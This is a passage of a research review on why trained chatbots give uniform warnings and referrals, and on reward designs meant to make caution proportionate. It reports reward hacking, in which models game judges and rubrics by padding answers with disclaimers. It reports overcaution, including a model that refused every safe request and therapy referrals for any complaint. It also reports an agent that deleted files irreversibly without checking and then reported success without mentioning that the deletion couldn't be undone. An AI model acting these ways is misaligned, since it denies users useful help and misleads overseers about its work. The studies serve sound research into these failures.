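Researchers also have a reason to exaggerate in these reports, because they usually earn more for severe flaws, and they often describe what an attacker "could" do next. In one report, a website let users change an account's email address without a password. Claude Opus 5.5 scored the flaw 6.1, reasoning that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, although the report did not claim this. When the team separated the observed effects from the claimed consequences, the score fell to 4.2. The correct score is debatable, since the flaw is rated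 8.1 in one public database and 3.5 in another. The 240-report test used older models such as GPT-4o, and Feng and colleagues tried newer ones on only four reports.

In *From Description to Score* (2025), Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues tested six models on short descriptions of more than 31,000 flaws. GPT-5 gave the right value for 79% of the individual components of the CVSS score, compared with 57% for always choosing the most common value. This result looks much better than Feng's partly because one wrong component can change the overall level. Combining all six models added only about one percentage point, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The reference scores are also unreliable. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite research in which 68% of human participants changed their ratings when they assessed the same flaws again.

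*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that five models consistently rated the risk in 18 cybersecurity scenarios lower than senior professionals did. The study used the professionals' opinion as its standard, and they may have been too pessimistic, but the result is a reason not to assume that every model overrates risk and needs correcting downwards.

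Car safety engineers rate the severity of a hazard separately from exposure to it, much as a model must do to match its warnings to the stakes. *SAFARI* (2026) compared 18 model set-ups with a simple rule. The rule gave the highest severity to any hazard involving a pedestrian or cyclist and otherwise relied on the difference in speed. It beat 12 of the 18 set-ups on severity but none on exposure, and the best set-up beat it on both.

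There is little evidence on code review. One popular review bot labels its comments "potential issue" or "nitpick", but *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) did not treat the labels as an ordered scale or test them against the seriousness of the bugs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, measured false alarms instead. Asking six models to explain and fix the code, as well as judge it, made them reject correct programs 5.4 percentage points more often, possibly because a request to explain what is wrong leads a model to find a fault.

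### Pausing before an irreversible action

An AI agent that can delete files or send money has to decide whether to check with the user first. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was told to permanently delete everything in a documents folder. It did so without checking, then reported success without mentioning that the deletion couldn't be undone. Such cases don't show how often agents fail to check.

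*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured the decision to go ahead more systematically, using 48 pairs of tasks designed to differ in one feature. In one pair, the agent moves a file to the Trash in one task and deletes it permanently in the other. Making an action irreversible reduced how often the ten models went ahead by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. These sizes are uncertain because 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also changed something else. Without those pairs, the effect of stakes rose to 100 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and fell from 42 to 12 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

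Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with human annotators more often than any other model, yet its decisions did not change in any of the 12 pairs about stakes. A model can therefore agree with annotators overall without adjusting its decisions to the stakes at all. The same model chose to ask permission in 47.5% of cases when it judged a proposed action, but in only 4.2% when it did the task itself. All ten models asked permission less often when acting, but the two tests differed in several ways, so Pochampally can't say why.

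When Pochampally gave three of the models a written rule for when to ask, they followed it with balanced accuracy of at least 97%. A developer can therefore require confirmation before every permanent deletion, but the agent still has to judge the stakes of dangers that no rule covers.

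## How reward signals produce uniform caution

Most chatbots refer nearly everyone who describes symptoms to a professional, even though they can rank cases by urgency fairly well. This is probably because a routine referral rarely scores badly in training. Raters may penalize a missing warning much more than a needless one, and they rarely record how much caution a case deserved. It is also easier for a model to learn a stock warning than to learn to choose one that fits the case. Some of these steps are better supported by evidence than others.

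### A rater's view of the two mistakes

Suppose a rater deducts 5 points from an answer that lacks a warning the person needed, and 0.2 points from an answer with a warning they didn't need. By the formula for a single warning, including it pays whenever the probability that the person needs it is above

0.2 / (0.2 + 5) ≈ 4%

The numbers are invented, but raters have reasons to favor caution. They make a serious mistake if they approve an answer that misses an emergency, while a needless "see a doctor" takes them a second to read, and they don't pay for the appointment.

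A threshold of 4% doesn't always lead a model to warn everyone. The chatbot in the earlier example warned 90% of the people in danger and 10% of the others. Anyone it left unwarned had only a 0.6% chance of being in danger, so not warning them was right even by this rater's standards.

But many people who describe symptoms do need care. In Reis and colleagues' sample, 66% of the patients needed to see a professional. If a model picked out those patients with the same accuracy, the people it cleared would still have an 18% chance of needing a professional, so it would score better by referring them too. Clearing anyone would improve its score only if it recognised more than 98% of the patients who needed a referral. A trained model would therefore refer almost everyone in a group like this.

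Raters rarely learn what happened to the patient, so the reward for including a warning depends on how likely the rater is to think one is missing without it. An anxious rater may deduct points from an answer about a sore throat that has no warning, even if nearly all such patients recover on their own. If the rater slightly prefers answers that end with a cautious line, adding a warning raises the score however small the danger.

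It is less clear that raters have such lopsided preferences. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares several collections of human judgments, including votes from general chatbot arenas, where people compare answers from different models. Arena voters showed roughly no preference for less harmful answers or for answers that raised ethical considerations. Neither trait is the same as a medical warning, but the result is evidence against a universal preference for caution.

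To find out how much raters mark down a response for a needless warning, a developer would have to vary the warning and compare the scores, because asking raters what they value wouldn't settle the question. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 chatbot responses rated by 1,396 people who had first stated how much they cared about seven qualities, including safety. Features outside the survey, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the seven qualities.

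### From a slight preference to a fixed habit

A comparison label records which answer the rater preferred, but not how much caution the question called for. A rater may only slightly prefer a sore throat answer that includes a referral, but think an asthma answer is dangerous without one. Both judgments produce the same label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues more generally that ratings on a scale preserve fine differences better than pairwise choices do.

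With many raters per question, the split in their votes would show how strong the preference was. But labels are expensive. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, had only one labeller each. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A reward model can pool votes on similar questions, but here that works only if it can detect which questions are similarly urgent.

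Even if the votes do capture the difference between the two cases, training can flatten it. Suppose a chatbot chooses between two versions of an answer that differ only in whether they include a referral. For direct preference optimisation, a common method that skips the reward model, the ideal result is

odds of a referral after training = odds before × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here p is the share of raters who prefer the version with the referral, and β sets how strongly training holds the chatbot to its original behaviour. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, set β to 0.1 when they used this method. With that value, and a chatbot that originally included the referral half the time, the formula gives these results:

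| Raters who prefer the referral | Answers with a referral after training |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 98% |
| 99% | Almost 100% |

If 60% of raters want a referral for the sore throat and 99% want one for the asthma, the trained chatbot includes one in 98% of sore throat answers and nearly all asthma answers. Real training stops short of this ideal, and real answers differ in many ways, but the calculation still shows how a mild preference can become a near-universal habit without any rater wanting that. The same effect would work in reverse, so a small majority against "I am not a doctor" could almost eliminate the phrase.

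In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model judge which of two answers was less harmful, guided by written principles. Training a chatbot on the judge's probabilities, such as 70% for one answer and 30% for the other, gave much better results than training it on only which answer won. When the judge reasoned step by step first, its probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%, and the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped. The team assessed these effects informally and didn't count warnings, but the result fits the idea that all-or-nothing labels encourage exaggerated behaviour.

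### The cheapest way to satisfy a judge

To choose the right warning, a model has to work out how dangerous the case is. A stock sentence advising the user to see a doctor requires no such work, fits almost any health question, and gets at least partial credit when a referral is needed. Training can therefore reinforce it long before the model learns to match its advice to the case.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how readily a model picks up a stock feature that a judge happens to favour. "Reward hacking" means raising the score without improving what the score should measure. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on an AI judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer contained a chosen feature. The features were particular words, blessings, self-praise and a set format. Each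 run used one feature and either health questions or general instruction-following tasks.

The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. Its total reward kept rising while its score excluding the bonus levelled off or fell. On health questions, training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 of training, depending on the run. Wang and colleagues used an odds ratio to measure how strongly the favoured feature was already associated with good answers. The ratio is above 1 when the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. Within each set of tasks, exploitation began earlier when the ratio was higher, though each set had only three runs.

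If the pattern holds more widely, referrals would be especially easy to exploit. Many good health answers contain a referral, so training would reinforce it along with the useful content around it. But Wang and colleagues did not test a bonus for disclaimers or referrals. Their bonus was also large and deliberate, whereas a real judge's preference for cautious language may be slight and inconsistent.

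### Exaggerated caution in 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, describes chatbots that gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This is the closest early record of the uniform referrals that Reis and colleagues later measured.

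Bai and colleagues blamed training that had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The chatbot's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range found in the human comparisons, while its helpfulness scores were still typical. The way they collected the data made this worse. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and then picked the more harmful of two, so the chatbot learned from their comparisons what to avoid but not what an excellent answer to a sensitive question looked like. A reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score, and it was easier to learn than being helpful.

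The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help. Because they changed the training, the improvement is better evidence of a cause than observation alone would be. But they didn't report the number of referrals before and after, or compare minor complaints with serious ones.

*Constitutional AI* reports a related problem from later the same year. When the team trained a model for too long on the AI judge's preferences, it became overly harsh or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts. Someone who asked whether white people were superior received a clear no, followed by assurances of their worth and an offer to listen. Because the boilerplate was reassurance rather than a warning, this example supports the general mechanism more than the specific claim about referrals.

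The team found that rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did using 16 different principles. The instructions given to human raters could also determine whether an evasive answer was preferred. Earlier raters had chosen the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasion. When the researchers told new raters to prefer thoughtful answers over evasive ones that were equally harmless, the older kind of chatbot received lower ratings in the later stages of its training.

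### Less doubt about facts, more safety language

Training can also remove cautious wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model to score 30 wordings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain answers such as "It's Nouakchott" scored 4.03 on average. Answers with expressions of certainty scored 0.82 and those with hedges scored −1.86.

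The human judgments behind the reward model were also slightly biased against expressions of doubt. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. People didn't favour expressions of certainty. Zhou and colleagues also found that the original versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while versions trained on human feedback did the reverse.

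When a user asked InstructGPT what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused such answers by telling labellers to reward humility about what the model knew, which the reward model then learned to favour. This is compatible with the earlier finding if raters tend to mark hedges down unless their instructions tell them otherwise.

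Reward models can also learn to favor hedges by accident. Puri and Prakash mainly studied reward models that learn to prefer harmful advice, but for comparison they trained a harmless one on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair labelled as better. The politer answers contained 37% more hedges. After training, the correlation between having more hedges than the alternative answer and scoring higher than it rose from 0.07 to 0.26 on a separate set of answers.

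The preference data were unusual, and the politer answers were also 29% longer and often had exclamation marks, so the reward model may have learned to prefer a softer style in general. Still, a developer who set out to reward courtesy would have produced a reward model that favoured hedges more. The harmful answers in the test contained more hedges than the sound ones. The original reward model never preferred a harmful answer, but the politeness-trained version did so in 9.5% of pairs, and Puri and Prakash suggest that its new sensitivity to hedges may be part of the reason.

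Training can stop a model from expressing doubt about facts while adding stock safety language. A rater could easily prefer "This is a tension headache. Consult a healthcare professional" to "This is probably a tension headache, but I can't rule out something else from what you've told me." The referral makes the first answer look responsible without weakening the diagnosis, whereas the hedge in the second may make it sound less knowledgeable.

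That preference would produce the worse answer for most readers. The first version omits the doubt, and its referral is too general for them to know how soon to act. Omitting the doubt matters because people take plain statements as confident ones. In a small experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on an AI's plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty.

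The chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested fit this account, since they often over-warned and almost always reported high confidence. But the studies of reward models measured hedges, not referrals, and Zhou and colleagues used short questions with known answers. To confirm this account, researchers would need to score hedges and referrals with the same reward model on the same health questions.

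### Rubrics that pay for disclaimers

Many developers now train models on rubrics, which could in principle specify exactly when an answer should include a warning. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined what a model learns from rubrics in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of the criteria that an AI judge counted as met.

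The researchers then sorted nearly 13,000 criteria by what they required. About 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to consult a healthcare provider. Less than 9% went to criteria that checked for an absence, such as no false statements or no invented details. Training with the more accurate of two AI judges had these effects:

| What the criterion rewards | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
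|---|---|---|---|
| Factual content | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence of unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Scores on criteria for safety disclaimers, which included referrals, rose by about 35 percentage points, more than for any other kind of criterion. The combined score on the two kinds that checked that something was absent fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

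These rubrics create an even stronger incentive to add disclaimers than the rater who deducts 0.2 points. A disclaimer earns credit if a criterion requires one, and otherwise leaves the score unchanged unless another criterion rules out padding or needless advice. Without such a penalty, the threshold is zero, and adding a disclaimer raises the expected score whenever there is any chance that the rubric requires it.

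The extra disclaimers didn't earn the answers higher safety ratings from other judges. Mahmoud and colleagues had three leading models compare answers from before and after training, without showing them the rubrics. The average safety rating fell from 5.76 to 5.61 out of 7, although the judges had instructions to give high marks for appropriate caveats. They rated the trained model as more complete but less accurate and much less concise, and preferred the original model on 78% of prompts. When given the rubrics, the same judges preferred the trained model on 86%.

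The result was milder on HealthBench. The trained model met 56.2% of the safety-disclaimer criteria in the benchmark's physician-written rubrics, up from 45.4%, and its safety rating barely changed. Its overall rating fell by about a quarter of a point, compared with a full point on the original prompts. HealthBench gives more weight to criteria that check that something is absent, so its rubrics may measure quality better, but the model was not trained on them.

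An inaccurate judge rewards generic language even more. When the researchers used GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the more accurate judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a requirement. Another was accepting text that was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. Such a judge might accept "see a doctor if you're worried" where the rubric required "go to the emergency department now".

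Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence about the rubrics as correlational, and they trained each version only once. A larger limitation for graded warnings is that each rubric was specific to one prompt, and the safety figures cover only prompts whose rubrics included a safety criterion. A rise from 26% to 60% could therefore mean that the model learned when a disclaimer was appropriate, or that it started adding one everywhere. Ratings for relevance and conciseness fell, which makes the second explanation more likely, but settling the question would require counting disclaimers on prompts that didn't need one.

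### Other explanations for uniform caution

Pretraining is the most obvious alternative source. Health websites and medicine leaflets often advise readers to consult a doctor, and a model that imitates them will do the same. Zhou and colleagues found that models hedged more before feedback training, which shows that cautious wording can appear without a reward. But pretraining can't explain why disclaimers became so much more common during Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric training. The model probably learns the wording in pretraining, and the reward then affects how often it uses it. The starting model in that study had already been trained to act as an assistant, so its 26% doesn't show how much caution came from pretraining alone.

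System prompts, which are instructions a company can place before every conversation without the user seeing them, may also add caution in some products, but they aren't necessary for uniform caution. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their model with no system prompt. Reis and colleagues found near-universal referrals with only a one-line instruction to be helpful.

Legal caution is harder to separate from the reward because it would act partly through the reward. A company worried about lawsuits may tell raters to penalise missing warnings or write disclaimers into its rubrics. But if liability were the main reason for the caution, "I am not a doctor" should have been among the last sentences to disappear, since it limits the company's responsibility most directly. Sharma and colleagues found that such disclaimers had almost vanished from answers to medical questions by 2025. This is only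 weak evidence against the legal explanation, because referring users to a professional also offers some protection, and lawyers may consider that enough.

Written policy can change behaviour, as the rewritten principles in *Constitutional AI* suggest. But the policies that OpenAI and Anthropic publish don't explain blanket referrals well, since both companies' policies discourage needless caution. A policy affects the model only after someone turns it into examples, labels or criteria. In that step, "recommend a professional when appropriate" can easily become a criterion that checks only whether the answer recommends one.

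Some of the caution may also be a reasonable response to missing information. ChatGPT Health, for example, sent far fewer people with minor complaints to a doctor once it had their test results. A doctor who had only one written message from a patient would also refer more people. Missing information doesn't explain why the referrals are so similar in wording and urgency, because a model that lacks information can still ask for it or say which symptoms would make the case urgent.

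These explanations could all be partly true, but the experiments don't show how much each contributes. A direct test of the rater example would change only the penalty for a needless warning and then count warnings at each level of urgency, and none of the experiments did this. *Constitutional AI* compared graded labels with all-or-nothing ones but didn't measure whether referrals became more selective. Zhou and colleagues found biases in reward models, as did Puri and Prakash, but neither group trained a chatbot on those models to see whether it inherited the biases. Mahmoud and colleagues did train a chatbot, but they kept the balance of their rubrics fixed and propose changing the weights or adding penalties as the next step.

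## Training experiments: rewarding proportionate urgency

None of the training experiments described here rewards a chatbot for matching the urgency of its warnings to the danger the user is in. Each addresses part of the problem, such as when to refuse, how harmful an answer is, how likely an event is, or how to stop a model from raising its score by padding its answers. A developer could combine these parts into a reward for proportionate urgency, but would need to test the combination.

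### Rewarding a behaviour only where it fits

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, OpenAI researchers Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report that their first attempt to train a chatbot on human safety ratings produced a model that refused every safe request in the test set. The annotators had ranked too few refusals of safe requests as bad, so the reward model never learned that refusing could be a mistake. The same could happen with warnings if the training data rarely ranked answers with needless referrals below answers without them.

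In another of their experiments, some annotators who ranked answers about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which users in other countries couldn't have used. These annotators were rewarding a referral that looked responsible, regardless of who was asking.

Mu and colleagues replaced the human safety ratings with a list of yes-or-no propositions about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model acts as the grader and estimates the probability φᵢ that each proposition is true. The total reward is

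reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

To set the weights, the team wrote rules that define ideal, less good and unacceptable answers for each type of request. They generated examples of each and chose weights that made the ideal answers score highest. A refusal gains points when someone asks for criminal advice but loses them when the request is harmless. A reward for graded warnings also needs to depend on the request, because "go to the emergency department now" should gain points when the symptoms are serious and lose them when they are minor.

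The team then compared three models, including one trained on human ratings after they had corrected the data. Researchers who knew the safety policy well judged the answers:

| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

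The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it weights both kinds of error equally. The rules clearly reduced needless refusals, but if half of all requests were unsafe, the model trained on human ratings would still be better for anyone who considers an unsafe answer more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal.

The quality of the grader also mattered, since models trained with weaker graders refused more safe requests. The largest grader judged the propositions correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest 44%. If a developer used a small grader to grade warnings, its mistakes might therefore make the model uniformly cautious again.

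### Penalties that grow with the harm in an answer

OpenAI later trained GPT-5 with a reward that depends on how serious a safety violation is. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the formula as

reward = h × s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. An answer that complies fully gets s = 1, a borderline violation gets something in between, and a severe one gets 0. Because the model multiplies the two scores, it can't make up for a severe violation by being useful. It can't earn much with a bare refusal either, since h would be close to 0. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a clear explanation of the refusal and a safer alternative.

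OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned to either comply or refuse. When a user asked for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge remotely, o3 gave full calculations for one wording of the request and refused another. GPT-5 withheld the figures but pointed to the relevant safety standards and the manufacturer's data.

GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of them could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

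GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, one with the new method and one with refusal training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new version's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. The reviewers found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the graded penalty, because the new version was also trained on different example answers and rewarded for indirect help.

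This reward grades the harm an answer could enable, not the danger the user is already in. Suppose the patient with worsening asthma asks for advice and the chatbot recommends seeing a doctor within 48 hours. That advice breaks no rule about weapons, hate speech or private data, so s stays at 1. The helpfulness judge might give the answer a lower score, but the formula penalizes it no more than an equally unhelpful answer about a sore throat.

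Yuan and colleagues measured the remaining failures on a scale that combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. A developer could set s by applying a similar scale to the user's situation.

### Rewards for accurate probabilities

Reinforcement learning on factual questions usually awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. A model loses nothing by guessing, and has no reason to say when it is unsure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the model to state its confidence q as well and added a Brier penalty:

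reward = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. One worry is that a model could play safe by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. A short calculation shows why this doesn't pay. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (p − q)²

The last term disappears when q equals p, so reporting its confidence honestly earns the model the most. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. A deliberate error earns 0, while an honest fifty-fifty guess earns 0.25 on average.

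The logarithmic score, which is also proper, would fail here. It adds the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, and this logarithm has no lower limit. An honest fifty-fifty guess would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberate error. Damani and colleagues show that their guarantee extends to other proper scoring rules only if they are bounded.

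They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions they had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets. Calibration error in this table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

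| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On similar questions, the model's confidence became almost exactly right with little loss of accuracy. On other questions, the error was less than half that of ordinary training but still 21 percentage points, which would be too large for a chatbot whose warning threshold is 10% or 25%.

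In this experiment, the model states its confidence in its own answer, whereas a warning depends on the probability that the user is in danger. When the model estimates that probability, it can't choose something easier to predict, so the scoring rule can be the whole reward and the logarithmic score can be used again.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained a model in this way on news events. They gave the open model GPT-OSS-120B 7,076 questions, such as whether a candidate would win an election, along with articles published before a cut-off date. They scored its probabilities against what happened later. Five training runs used the same data and settings but different proper scoring rules, and the team tested each model on 965 further questions:

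| Reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Training cut calibration error by about half or more under four of the five rules. It hardly changed ranking accuracy, which is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. So training mostly corrected the size of the probabilities rather than their order. Chatbots that rank cases well but set their thresholds badly need this kind of correction.

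The Beta(2,8) rule gives most weight to decision thresholds around 12.5%, which suits someone who considers a miss seven times as bad as a false alarm. Beta(8,8) gives most weight to thresholds near 50%, and it improved calibration least. Beta(2,8) did no better here than the logarithmic score, although it seems well suited to warnings.

The test was not designed to find such an advantage. The events asked about happened in 28.5% of the questions, far more often than emergencies would among a chatbot's users, and the main comparison used one training run per rule. When the team repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs, the small differences in overall performance varied from run to run. The model trained on the logarithmic score did consistently show less random variation in its forecasts. Turtel and colleagues suggest that this matters when someone acts on a single forecast, as a person asking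 about chest pain would.

### Training on ordered levels

Pairwise labels don't record how strongly a rater prefers an answer. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, keep that information. Their raters placed each comparison on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The reward model scores both answers, and d is the difference between the scores. Its probability that a rater chooses level k or lower is

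1 / (1 + exp(d − tₖ))

The thresholds tₖ are learned along with the scores. The same combination of ordering and thresholds describes how a chatbot assigns urgency levels, but here the levels measure how strongly a rater prefers one answer over another.

On 448 test comparisons, the reward model predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The researchers also trained reward models with older methods and fitted thresholds to them afterwards, and the best of these scored 16.1% and 48.7%. The new method had mixed results at simply picking the better answer. On a standard benchmark, it scored 84.3% with one base model, against 80.2% for the best older method, but 76.8% with another, against 80.7%.

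This could reduce the flattening that pairwise labels cause. It would not remove a mild preference for needless referrals, so raters would still need a reason to mark those referrals down.

The method also worked well with biased labels. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted the labels by one level, the thresholds moved to compensate, and the benchmark score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. This adjustment would not correct biased urgency labels. If clinicians rated every case one level too high, a model trained on their labels would learn to over-warn by one level, and a test that used the same clinicians' labels would not reveal it.

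The ranked probability score is a more direct way to train on ordered levels because it gives a larger penalty for probability placed further from the correct level. Deka tried it on small biomedical models that choose among fixed options instead of writing text. Adding it and the spherical score to ordinary training improved accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. After a standard correction to the finished models' probabilities, no training objective gave clearly better calibration than the ordinary one.

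That is weak evidence against using the ranked score for urgency. Only one of the eight tasks in the accuracy average, a set of patients' drug reviews, used ordered levels, so even a real benefit there would barely have changed the average.

Deka also found that the way rewards were normalized mattered more than the scoring rule. A published reinforcement learning recipe that divided rewards by their standard deviation, a common practice, was 2.5 to 3.0 points less accurate than ordinary training. Removing that division and using a better baseline for comparing rewards recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. Turtel and colleagues left out a similar division because it changes the scale of the reward from one question to the next, which can distort the incentive to report honest probabilities.

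### Rubrics that padding can't satisfy

Mahmoud and colleagues found that training on medical rubrics filled answers with disclaimers, but judges did not rate the answers as safer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to how developers add up the criteria. It also comes closest to testing what happens to triage advice during training.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum. On HealthBench, they measured coverage, the score on each question's own rubric, and appropriateness, the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, including whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one answer, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

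To find out why, they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the training reward changed. Mentioning an extra item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points. When the reward is a weighted sum, a model can therefore leave out "go to the emergency department" and more than make up the loss by mentioning a few loosely related terms.

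Their remedy groups the criteria into two to five "dimensions" that follow the stages of a consultation: ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests, and deciding where the patient should go. A dimension earns points only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Each also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the points whatever else the answer contains. The researchers compared several versions:

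| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Shortening the answers barely helped, so length was not the main cause. Grouping the criteria helped, but a single overall score worked just as well. The important change seems to be no longer giving the model separate points for each item.

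Every version trained by reinforcement learning still gave much less appropriate answers than the untrained model. Points still add up across the dimensions, so the model could earn more by writing more. Training the model to imitate good example answers worked far better. It scored 66.3 for appropriateness, with about the same coverage as the grouped rubrics. This training lowered the model's score on a medical exam by 5.7 points, but a developer who wants clear emergency referrals has good reason to start with examples.

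Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, penalise padding directly. Their judge splits an answer into sentences and checks whether each is factually correct and necessary for meeting the rubric. Precision P is the share of sentences that pass both checks, and recall R is the share of the rubric that the answer covers. The basic version of the reward is their harmonic mean:

reward = 2PR / (P + R)

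Each criterion has one unit of credit, which the judge divides among the sentences that address it. If a model uses three sentences to give the same advice, such as seeing a doctor, each sentence gets a third of the credit, and some may no longer count as necessary.

With the usual reward, a 7-billion-parameter model's medical answers averaged 9,195 characters, and an AI judge preferred them to the untrained model's answers only 3.1% of the time. With the new reward, the answers averaged 3,533 characters and won 68.0% of the time, while recall fell only from 35.7% to 32.5%. When criteria that forbid unwanted content were given more weight instead, the answers still averaged 9,106 characters and won 8.5% of the time.

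This method removes much of the text that can obscure a warning, but it gives the model little incentive to choose the right warning. Suppose an answer about a sore throat covers the whole rubric in 19 useful sentences and adds one needless referral. The referral lowers precision from 100% to 95%, but it lowers the reward only from 1 to 0.97. If the rubric includes a referral, the sentence counts as necessary and doesn't lower the reward.

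### Changing the levels after training

A developer can also correct the urgency levels a model assigns without changing the model itself. Weilnhammer and colleagues' relabelling rules made psychiatric triage more accurate, and Deka's correction of finished models improved calibration at least as much as the choice of training objective did. These corrections take almost no computation and need only a modest set of labelled cases.

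Adding thresholds to a finished reward model works when the model already separates slight preferences from strong ones. The thresholds that Afsharrad and colleagues added this way performed much worse than thresholds learned during training, probably because the older training methods had not taught the models to make that distinction.

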